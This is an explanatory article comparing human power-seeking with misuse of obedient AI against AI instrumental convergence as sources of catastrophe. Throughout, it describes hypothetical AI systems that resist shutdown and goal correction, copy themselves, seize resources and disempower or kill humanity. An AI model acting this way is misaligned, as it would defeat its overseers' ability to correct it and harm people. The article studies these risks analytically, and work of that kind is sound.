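# Human power-seeking compared with AI instrumental convergence as a source of catastrophe

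## What is being compared

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence deals largely with two dangers. People may use a powerful AI to do great harm, or an AI may do great harm in pursuit of goals that its makers never meant it to have. Either could end in human extinction, or in a world where almost nobody has any say over what happens next. One argument for treating the AI as the larger danger has three steps:

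1. Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, so few people would use an AI for that purpose even if they could.
2. Many of the goals that an AI might end up with would make human control an obstacle, which would give the AI a reason to disempower humanity or kill it.
3. Misaligned AI is therefore a larger danger than human misuse of AI.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives a version of this argument as a reason why longtermists, who put great weight on the far future, might work on misaligned AI before working on misuse if they fear extinction.

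Critics object that the argument relies on different standards for people and AIs. Under it, a person is dangerous only if they want everyone dead for its own sake, while an AI is dangerous if it would push humanity aside in pursuit of some other goal. If the looser standard applies to people too, the dangerous ones include anyone who would use an AI to take control of the world for wealth, security or rank. Some critics go further and argue that people are the greater danger. The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* ranks the deliberate use of AI for evil first. But the objection alone does not support that conclusion, since AI could still be the greater danger when both are judged by the same standard.

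### Goals, means and who is to blame

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman loves her grandchildren's company, that company is a final goal for her, and the train ticket she buys to visit them is an instrumental one. The same thing can be either kind of goal. Most people want money for what it can buy, but a miser wants it for its own sake.

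Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of drivers, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel wherever they are going. For an AI, the fuel would be power and resources. The best-known version of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the summary given by *The Veto Variable* (2026), sufficiently capable goal-directed agents converge on a common set of sub-goals. Such an agent could do harm without disliking anyone. AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* compares this to the way people cause the mass death of insects without any strong feeling about them.

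*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrow technical definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. It is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones they meant it to have. Suppose a shop installs an AI to settle customers' complaints, but training leaves it with the goal of getting complaints marked as settled. It may then talk customers out of complaining, which the shop never wanted. Misuse is harm that people do through an AI that obeys them, as when a fraudster has one write letters in a bank's name. Because the fraudster's AI may be perfectly aligned with the fraudster, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a dilemma in which successful alignment removes the danger of misalignment but increases the danger of misuse.

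In practice the line between human and AI power-seeking is blurred, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, would drop it altogether. His *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) argues that once AIs act as agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to do something autonomously, and what follows will look much as it would if the AI had started it. He proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, without specifying who is in charge. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) likewise places the basic danger in the power that superintelligent AI would confer, whether or not the AI goes rogue. This may be the better way to think for someone who builds monitoring systems, but it does not help with the ranking. The three-step argument depends on how common certain motives are among people and among AIs, so it requires distinguishing whose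 motives set events going.

### Four cases

There are four cases, depending on whether a human or an AI does the harm and whether the agent wants the harm for its own sake or accepts it as a means.

| | Harm wanted for its own sake | Harm accepted as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **A human with an obedient AI** | A man who wants humanity to end has an AI help him design a pathogen, and releases it. | A head of state whose military AI obeys him alone seizes lasting control. He wants security and glory, and has opponents killed because they stand in his way. |
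| **An AI acting for itself** | An AI comes out of training on war simulations with a lasting desire to see people dead. | An AI that wants to run as many calculations as possible cuts people off from the power grid, because they might switch it off and because it can use the electricity. |

The three-step argument compares the man with the pathogen to the AI with the calculations, so both the agent and the kind of motive change. Critics want to keep the kind of motive the same and compare that AI to the head of state. The head of state's case follows a scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The profile describes military systems whose training makes them loyal to one official rather than the law, and which that official could use to stage a coup.

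Real motives fit the columns badly, especially human ones. Some people enjoy domination, so subordinating others is part of their final goal, even though anyone's death is not. 80,000 Hours also thinks people willing to seize power would quite likely have other bad traits, and might actively want to cause harm. A human ruler could therefore do more damage than his practical aims required, and a comparison confined to the right-hand column would leave out that extra damage.

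### Power over others and power to achieve things

Arguments about human and AI power-seeking both use the word "power", which has more than one meaning. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power over people does not always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, can direct a team with its consent and for its good. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate. Domination always has a loser, but someone can gain power-to without anyone losing, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while other people grow healthier.

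Bales points out that instrumental convergence is fundamentally a claim about power-to, since money, computing and energy help with almost any goal. An AI gaining these resources doesn't imply that humans lose anything, and moving directly from one to the other conflates two senses of "power". The argument needs a further step to connect the AI's gain to human loss, and Bales considers two candidates.

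An AI might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. For this, the AI must be strong enough to control people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their interference, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. The argument is also simplest if the AI would gain more by force than by trade, which is far from certain. Nations often benefit from one another's labour more cheaply through trade than through war, and an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from them and from any AIs they still controlled.

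The other candidate is resources. An AI could take what people need, or make the world less hospitable to them, without seeking to command anyone. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which stretch over long times and large scales. His example is a trading system whose goal is to make ever more money by any means, rather than to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute. He finds the case for radical human disempowerment relatively strong if AIs have such goals and vastly superior abilities, but he considers the existing arguments for that assumption speculative.

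Bales sets aside people who seize power with AI, but his distinction also poses a problem for the critics' reply. Power-seeking looks so common mostly because people want power-to, such as a better salary, a larger laboratory or freedom from a landlord. They can get these without subordinating anybody. Presumably fewer people want to command a party or an army, and fewer still want to command everyone. Obedient AI might narrow this difference by making control easy and safe to take. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, but they cite an earlier report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for this and don't estimate how many people would.

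### Three grades of outcome

The comparison also depends on how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. Extinction means the death of every human. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but nearly all of them lose any say over their future for good. Under a recoverable tyranny, they lose that say for years or decades and later win some of it back. Here, *catastrophe* means extinction or permanent disempowerment, and does not include a recoverable tyranny, however many people it kills.

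If the outcome is extinction, the three-step argument is stronger than the critics' objection suggests. A would-be ruler generally wants living subjects, and Hutchinson says more generally that other people's survival tends to be useful for human goals. This claim is about humans' instrumental goals, so it does not mix final goals with instrumental ones. If it is right, ordinary ambition seldom gives anyone a reason to kill everybody, and the people to count are mainly those with omnicidal intent (the wish to kill all human beings) and those who would risk everyone's death in a struggle for power.

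AI takeover, in which AIs gain control over humanity against its will, does not necessarily mean extinction either. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives several reasons why people might die: killing large numbers could help an AI to win or keep power, failed attempts could kill many, and the industrial expansion after a takeover would kill humans by default. William MacAskill, a philosopher who replied to Hutchinson's post, nevertheless thought that if humanity is disempowered, the chance that the species outlasts this century is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. He estimated that present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if a small fraction of AIs had a slight wish to keep some humans around. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, replied that there are quite compelling arguments for extinction as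 the most likely result. None of these views rests on measurement, but they do mean that we can't assume every AI with reason to take control would kill everyone.

If permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, human ambition is enough to cause one, because a person can take away everyone else's power while still needing most of them alive. The critics' comparison then becomes the natural one. This scenario is usually called human takeover, in which one person or a small group gains control over humanity with the help of obedient AI. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why such rule might never end. Strikes and uprisings would be much less effective once machines do the work and the fighting, an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and a single world power would have no outside enemies.

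A careless definition can settle the ranking of the two sources at this grade before any evidence is considered. Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated if, for example, humans kept most of Earth's resources and lived well there while AIs ran the rest of the galaxy. But Bales defines disenfranchisement for the species as a whole, so a civilisation that follows the whims of one human dictator still counts as under human influence. By that measure a human takeover cannot disenfranchise humanity, and AI ranks first by definition. If the measure is instead whether nearly every individual loses influence, the definition favours neither a human takeover nor an AI takeover.

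All recoverable tyrannies so far have been run by humans. The Khmer Rouge, which 80,000 Hours cites as a case of unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and lost the country when Vietnam invaded. An AI could in principle produce something similar. Bales mentions a system that disempowers people only until it is so capable that they neither threaten it nor have anything to offer it. Past tyrannies are good evidence that some people will seize power and kill on a vast scale to keep it, but they don't show how many of those regimes would have lasted for ever with obedient AI.

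### The four positions

There are four main responses to the critics' objection. The first is that hostile aims, which include the indifference stressed in *If Anyone Builds It* as well as malice, are rare among people and common among AIs, so the original ranking stands. The second, which is close to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, is that ordinary ambition is the fair comparison and that obedient AI in human hands is itself a catastrophic danger. The third is that people may well seize power with AI, but a human ruler would do less harm with it than a misaligned AI would. The fourth is that most people's restraint about power is a reason to doubt the case about AI too. Thorstad (2026) supports this doubt on different grounds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to show that AIs would permanently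 disempower humanity.

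## The view that hostile aims are rare among people and common among AIs

Hardly anyone disputes the first step in the argument for the original ranking, that very few people want everyone dead. Defenders of the ranking also claim that many AIs would have a reason to take control and few would have a reason to keep people alive afterwards. This claim rests on an argument about goals and means that researchers have developed since the late 2000s, first informally and later with mathematics.

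### Drives that come with almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop them.

The robot also has a reason to get richer. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that it could spend money on chess books and tutors. Making copies of itself would also help, because losing any one copy would then matter less.

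In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) explains why such a system would also protect its goals. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, its later actions would destroy what it now values. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, even when its designers are trying to correct a mistake.

Omohundro expects these drives in almost any sufficiently powerful AI, however it is built, because he thinks such systems would come to act more and more consistently. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles, wasting time and fuel. An AI able to rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove flaws like this. It would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory, which ranks outcomes consistently and picks the action with the best expected result. Omohundro allows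 for some exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a taste for costly revenge to deter attackers. He also calls the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent them.

Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 in his thesis of instrumental convergence. In the wording Thorstad quotes, Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

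Suppose one AI wants to make as many paper clips as possible and another wants to prove as many theorems as possible. Each will achieve more if it keeps running and has more energy and computers. Each also benefits if nobody can switch it off, change its goals or take its computers. An AI without broadly-scoped goals, such as one that only has to organize a museum's records by Friday, would gain much less from any of this.

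Staying alive and having money help people get most of what they want too, so instrumental convergence alone doesn't make AIs more dangerous than people. Those who rank AIs as more dangerous have to add that people face restraints an AI might not. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, people are roughly evenly matched with one another and gain a lot from cooperation, so a bid for extreme power is seldom worth the effort. An AI might be far more capable than any human and need nothing from us, and it would not have evolved our instincts for kinship and collaboration.

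### Carlsmith's six premises

A motive for seeking power isn't yet a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the steps in between and asked how likely they were to occur by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what power over people would allow them to do. Each of his six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true:

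1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them).
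5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Instrumental convergence supports the claims that safe systems are hard to build and that some deployed systems will seek power. If power helps with most objectives, an AI with the wrong objective will probably have a reason to seek it, whatever the mistake was. Designers would have to find one of the few useful objectives that power doesn't help with, or give the AI other values that outweigh its reasons to seek power.

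Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. He is more cautious about the popular analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate is said to depend on humans because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People will also shape much of what goes into an AI, while chimpanzees did not influence human evolution.

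Carlsmith first put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers who reviewed his argument gave probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, began with a median of 0.3% and reached a joint figure of 1% after discussing the arguments. These estimates vary too widely to show whether misaligned AI is a greater danger than misuse.

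The comparison with human ambition begins with the premise that it is hard to build systems that don't seek power, because that is the first premise about the AI's motives. Powerful AI could be affordable, and people could have strong incentives to build it, even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. The premise about power-seeking depends on how many objectives make power worth having.

### Counting the goals that favour power

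*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a mathematical question. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a set of actions that move an agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. At 0 the agent cares only about the next step, and at 1 only about its average reward in the long run.

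Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s measures how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent has high power in a state if it can reach many other states from there, because it can then go to whichever ones have the highest reward under its reward function.

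A small example shows why most reward functions favour keeping options open. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a corridor from which it can settle permanently in a workshop, a library or a garden. Its reward depends only on the final outcome. The four outcomes can be ranked without ties in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the robot should always take the branch that contains the highest-ranked outcome.

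| Favourite outcome | Number of orderings | Better branch |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 6 | Left |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |
| Library | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |

Going right is better in 18 of the 24 orderings, or three-quarters, because the right-hand branch contains more of the possible favourites. This is true even if the robot has no fear of being off.

The robot's power can be calculated from the same orderings. If the best outcome is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, going left earns the robot an average of 2.5 points, the average value of being off. Going right lets it get 4 points in 18 orderings and its second choice, worth 3, in the other 6, for an average of (18 × 4 + 6 × 3) / 24 = 3.75 points. Going right therefore gives the robot more power, as well as being the better choice more often.

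The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an ordering ranks being off first, swapping the places of being off and the workshop gives an ordering that favours going right. Every ordering that favours the left therefore has at least one partner that favours the right. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever the long-run outcomes available on one branch include a copy of those available on the other. Power-seeking is then optimal for at least half of the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states.

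A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the result for the small environment in the earlier paper, where avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the arrangements, the same ratio as in the robot example. The proportion can rise with the number of alternatives. If the right-hand corridor led to 99 rooms, being off would rank first in only one ordering in a hundred. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes, dying at once would be best under perhaps one reward function in a million.

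### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the original theorem sees the whole state of its environment and always acts optimally, but real AIs do neither. Turner and Tadepalli relax the assumption of optimal action by studying a range of decision rules, including some that learn from experience, and find similar tendencies in many of them.

The agent must also be patient. If the robot valued only the next step's reward, it would compare being off with standing in the corridor and ignore the rooms beyond. Without information about the rewards, either option would be equally likely to be better. This need for patience is the formal counterpart of Bales's point about broadly-scoped goals.

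Counting orderings also gives each one equal weight, as though the robot's makers had chosen its goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad goes further, arguing that one can learn little about how an agent will behave from what happens when its values are shuffled.

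Even within the model, the action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which such an action has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal when rewards are uniformly random. Their theorem applies to choices between two sets of long-run outcomes that have the right symmetry, and they think such choices are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

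The largest gap is between keeping options open and taking them away from other people. There are no other agents in the example of the robot at the fork. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved this and do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. The ranking depends on a conclusion about what Bales calls power-over, while the theorem is about what he calls power-to.

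The theorem still helps defenders of the ranking answer critics who had suggested that people fear power-hungry machines only because they imagine machines to be like themselves. The orderings show that a preference for staying switched on can arise without any human-like instinct. But in 2023 the case was still mostly theoretical. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no public example of a misaligned AI doing it.

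### Goals that leave no place for people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that took control probably wouldn't leave everyone alive, because very few of the things it might want are best achieved by a world full of living people. They expect training to produce strange goals, because developers reward an AI for what it does, and it can come to want something that merely accompanied the rewarded behaviour.

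80,000 Hours gives a small example of this kind of mistake. Researchers trained an AI to win a simple racing game in which a shiny coin always lay along the way. When they moved the coin off the shortest route, the AI still went for it and sometimes lost. Chasing coins is harmless in a game, but the example shows how a goal can fit everything that happened in training and still differ from what the designers wanted.

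A much more capable AI that wanted to run as many calculations as possible could put power stations and computers on the land where people live and grow food. Every person it left there would reduce the number of calculations it could run, and nothing in its goal would make up for that loss. The same is true of an AI that wants paper clips or proofs. An AI will spare people for their own sake only if it wants something that involves them, such as their company or their welfare.

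Human-like tastes might not make an AI safe either. 80,000 Hours considers an AI that picks up a jumble of goals from human writing, such as a love of knowledge and play. It might gather resources to invent ever more complex games, which it could play without us. It might also see little to gain from a deal with people, much as humans don't negotiate with wild animals before destroying their habitat.

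This argument is strongest for an AI with one overriding goal. An AI with hundreds of goals would let people survive if just one of them favoured it, provided that keeping people alive didn't interfere too much with the others. MacAskill estimates that present civilisation needs a tiny part of the solar system's resources, which suggests that the interference could be small. So even if nearly all possible goals, taken one at a time, give no weight to human survival, it doesn't follow that nearly all possible AIs would let everyone die. That depends on how many goals an AI has, and on whether people seem a threat to it while it is still taking control.

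### Why omnicidal intent might be the fair human match

Defenders can answer the charge of a double standard by saying that they ask the same question about people and AIs, namely whether an agent has a reason to leave people alive, given everything it wants and needs.

An ambitious person nearly always has aims that require other people to be alive. A head of state who wants glory, and whose military AI obeys only him, still needs people to admire him. He may also want heirs to succeed him and subjects to rule, even if machines do all the work. He needs food and air, so he needs a planet on which humans can live. His ambition may lead him to kill a great many people, but it also gives him reasons not to kill everyone.

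Defenders of this view consider it misleading to compare the AI that wants calculations with the head of state just because both seek power as a means. The AI has no use for admirers or heirs, and it doesn't need breathable air. An indifferent human is not a close match either. A recluse may not care whether anyone else lives, but he would gain nothing by killing eight billion people and would probably die trying. Only a person who wants everyone dead has aims that leave as little room for survivors as the AI's do. The defenders conclude that the comparison should count people with omnicidal intent, even though the AI itself is indifferent.

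This is a good defence in the case of extinction. Even a ruler who killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. To cause extinction deliberately, he would also have to kill his own supporters and family.

But the defence leaves out recklessness. A ruler who wants living subjects might still threaten his enemies with an engineered pathogen, or release one believing that his side has a vaccine. If he is wrong, everyone may die even though nobody wanted that. Presumably more people would take such a gamble than would set out to kill everyone, though each of them still has a reason for caution that an indifferent AI lacks.

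The defence is much weaker if permanent disempowerment also counts as a catastrophe. A ruler who wants subjects has reason to keep people alive but also to keep them powerless, and would not be included in a count of people with omnicidal intent.

That count is hard to combine with Carlsmith's argument. His fifth premise describes the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which need not involve extinction, and 80,000 Hours also holds that an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. If an AI that keeps people alive but powerless counts towards the danger from AI, a person who would use obedient AI to do the same has to count towards the danger from people. Defenders of the view can still argue that a larger share of AIs than of people would seize that kind of control. But they would then have to estimate how many people would seize it if they had the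 chance, and the rarity of omnicidal intent is almost no evidence of that.

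## The view that ordinary ambition is the fair comparison

A count of the people who would seize lasting control has to include some whose ambitions are quite ordinary. Critics of the original ranking build their case on such people, in four steps:

1. Power helps people achieve most of their aims, just as it would help most AIs.
2. Many people therefore want more power, and some want a great deal of it.
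3. Obedient AI could give one of them, or a small group, control over everyone else.
4. Other people's interests would then count only as far as the winners cared about them.

If all four steps hold, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still bring about permanent disempowerment.

### Why people with enough power seek more

The idea that people seek power as a means to other ends is centuries older than AI. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argued that people can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more, so even those who don't hope for greater pleasures and would be content with moderate power may seek more of it. A farmer who is happy with one field may still want the hill above it, because whoever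 owns the hill could cut off his water.

Hobbes's example is kings, who have more power than anyone else and still work to secure it, through laws at home and wars abroad. He also denied that there is any single highest good that would leave people satisfied once they reached it. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he argued that agents who want different things would seek the same means.

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that people's rough equality in ability leads to conflict. Each person can hope to get what he wants, so two people who want something they can't share become enemies. They try to destroy or subdue each other, mainly to stay alive but sometimes only for pleasure.

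This reason for seeking power depends on insecurity. In Hobbes's account, kings who have made themselves safe turn to other desires, such as fame, comfort or admiration. A ruler whose AI could defeat any opponent would be safer than any king has been, and would no longer need to conquer or terrorise people to protect himself. But he would still have a reason not to give power back, since whoever received it might use it against him. Hobbes's argument therefore gives more reason to expect such a ruler to keep control than to expect him to be cruel.

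### From more power to control over everyone

Most people who want security don't try to rule, as Hobbes recognised. He thought people who love comfort, fear death or want leisure for learning tend to obey a common power, while those who long for military command tend to keep wars going.

Nielsen accepts that most people don't want to blow up the world, but he still thinks many strongly desire power over others, which he considers an inborn instinct. One of his examples is the colonial powers, which destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations, often out of indifference more than malice. This is probably the closest human parallel to the AI that clears people away because they are using its electricity. But the example concerns states acting against people who couldn't stop them, and it doesn't show how many individuals would want to do the same to everyone. The argument may hold even if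 few would, provided those few are likely to be in charge of a powerful AI.

Fear could also lead people who have no wish to dominate to seek power. Hobbes observed that people who fear oppression either strike first or look for allies. For example, a defence minister might believe that a hostile country is a month away from an AI that nobody could resist. She might then seize control of her own country's AI and use it against the rival, even though she would have been happy for nobody to have such an AI.

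Rivalry of this kind could cause extinction as well as disempowerment. Nielsen discusses Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that some cheap, easily made technology may be capable of ending humanity. One candidate is mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror images of the usual molecules and which some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise. Nielsen expects competition for power to push people towards such technologies, although he says nobody yet knows of one that would certainly end humanity.

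Ambition and the wish for an apocalypse can also coexist. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the end of the world to trying to cause it, and they expected its members to be among the survivors. A count limited to people who want everyone dead would exclude these leaders.

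### The alignment dilemma

If a misaligned AI could overpower humanity for its own purposes, an obedient AI with the same abilities could presumably do so for its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that anyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second. They are discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work.

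The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI would help its operators rule the world as readily as it would help them cure malaria, because it tries to do whatever they want. He expects a group with a monopoly on such an AI to have far more power than any present technology could provide.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an AGI alignment dilemma, in which developers who avoid a takeover by the AI risk a takeover by whoever controls it. Human takeover seems to require alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan for a dictatorship using an AI that won't follow instructions.

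The danger from obedient AI might also last longer than the danger from misalignment, which should fall and stay low if researchers learn how to align AIs reliably. Even then, an obedient AI would obey each new owner. If every change of control carried a 2% chance of bringing in someone who would seize power permanently, the chance of this happening at least once in 35 changes would be about 50%. The 2% is invented, and good institutions could make the true figure much lower, but even a small risk adds up if it recurs with every change of control.

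None of this shows that the owner would want to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power, but they are judging a position nobody has ever held.

### Those inside and outside the alignment target

The *alignment target* is the person or group whose goals an AI is supposed to share. Suppose a government aligns its AI with the 20 members of its cabinet. The AI then gives no weight of its own to the aims of the more than eight billion people outside the target. Those aims matter only if the ministers happen to care about them, and nothing limits how badly the AI may frustrate them. The ministers are also at risk from one another, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that any part of the target group could try to use the AI for its own benefit.

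A larger alignment target leaves fewer people out. If the government aligned the AI with all its citizens, only foreigners would be left out. If the target included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be, and the claim that alignment by definition leads to misuse would fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore don't think Friederich's conceptual argument is enough.

They doubt that a broad target would protect people in practice, because the methods that give an AI its goals can also replace them. In one method, people rate an AI's answers and developers train it towards the answers people prefer. In another, developers alter the patterns of activity inside the AI to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. Both methods work just as well in the opposite direction. A company could align its AI with all of humanity and realign it with its chief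 executive the next day. A government could force the company's engineers to make the change, and a thief who stole the finished model could make it himself.

An AGI might refuse to be misused, and if it had a fixed goal of resisting misuse, it would probably be capable enough to succeed most of the time. But customers don't want an assistant that resists their instructions, and safety researchers often want AIs to accept correction so that people can fix mistakes in the AIs' goals. Whoever controls the means of correction can also give the AI worse goals.

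Much depends on whether an AI's goals change when its owner's do. Suppose a general and his AI both want to win a war. If the alignment is *static*, the AI keeps the goals he has now and may go on fighting after he decides to make peace. If the alignment is *dynamic*, the AI's goals change with his, so it would help him negotiate, but it would also help him overthrow his government if he decided to.

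Static alignment makes long schemes harder to carry out, because the owner will lose control of the AI once their goals diverge. But the AI is then misaligned, which brings back the danger of an AI takeover. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem but makes the owner more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind today's methods produce. Training an AI to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of people's preferences seems to produce static alignment.

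### Why the dilemma is really a tradeoff

In a strict dilemma, every possible AGI would carry a high risk of one catastrophe or the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the strict version because alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to take over, but not well enough for someone to build a dictatorship with it. Another could pose both dangers if it were obedient enough to help with a single catastrophic attack but misaligned enough to seize power later.

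Some misaligned AIs, such as those without broadly scoped goals, might pose little danger. An AI guided by habits, each suited to a particular situation, might also be less likely to seek extreme power than one that plans everything around a single goal. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that such habits could themselves include dangerous power-seeking.

They conclude that, other things being equal, better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse more likely. They argue that several current methods probably have this effect, but they call the matter speculative and acknowledge that they examined only a few methods.

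The tradeoff isn't fixed. Slowing a race between companies or countries could reduce both dangers, since a race rewards recklessness about both. Independent checks before an AI's release could also reduce both. Research that makes an AI's goals more stable might also prevent some misuse without giving anyone finer control over the AI.

Of the differences they identify, the role of society may matter most for the ranking. Whether people misuse AGI depends on who has access to it, what they want and who is watching them. But if someone releases an AI that wants to disempower humanity and is strong enough to do it quickly, social arrangements will have little effect on the outcome. The risk of a takeover by humans could therefore be high under some institutions and low under others, even with the same technology.

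The tradeoff does not show which danger is greater. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow that alignment methods may be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the larger danger can accept all their claims about the tradeoff and still work mostly on alignment.

### Good intentions and different values

The winner considered so far wants power for security or advantage. Catastrophe could also come from what people want to do with power once they have it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. They are allies today, but with much more control, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most of the world's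 resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss.

According to this argument, AI may also help some people bring about the future they want, which could be a catastrophe by the standards of almost everyone else. These people needn't be selfish, and in the utilitarian's case humanity would die out even though nobody hated it. Unlike most would-be dictators, a person devoted to a moral theory may not need living subjects. But people rarely follow their theories that far, and nobody knows how many would if they could.

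Values that look compatible can conflict over resources. AI Impacts quotes an example from Katja Grace, one of its researchers, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the energy from the other.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how far this problem goes, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might, if it had complete control, fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated endlessly. Yudkowsky thinks that losing this one value would make the future worthless.

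The general worry is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices and disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines run together between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger going between those stations can take any of them. Beyond that stretch the lines separate, and two trains can end up on opposite sides of the region. An agent engaged in extreme optimization reshapes the whole world to fit its values as closely as possible, which is like riding to the last stop.

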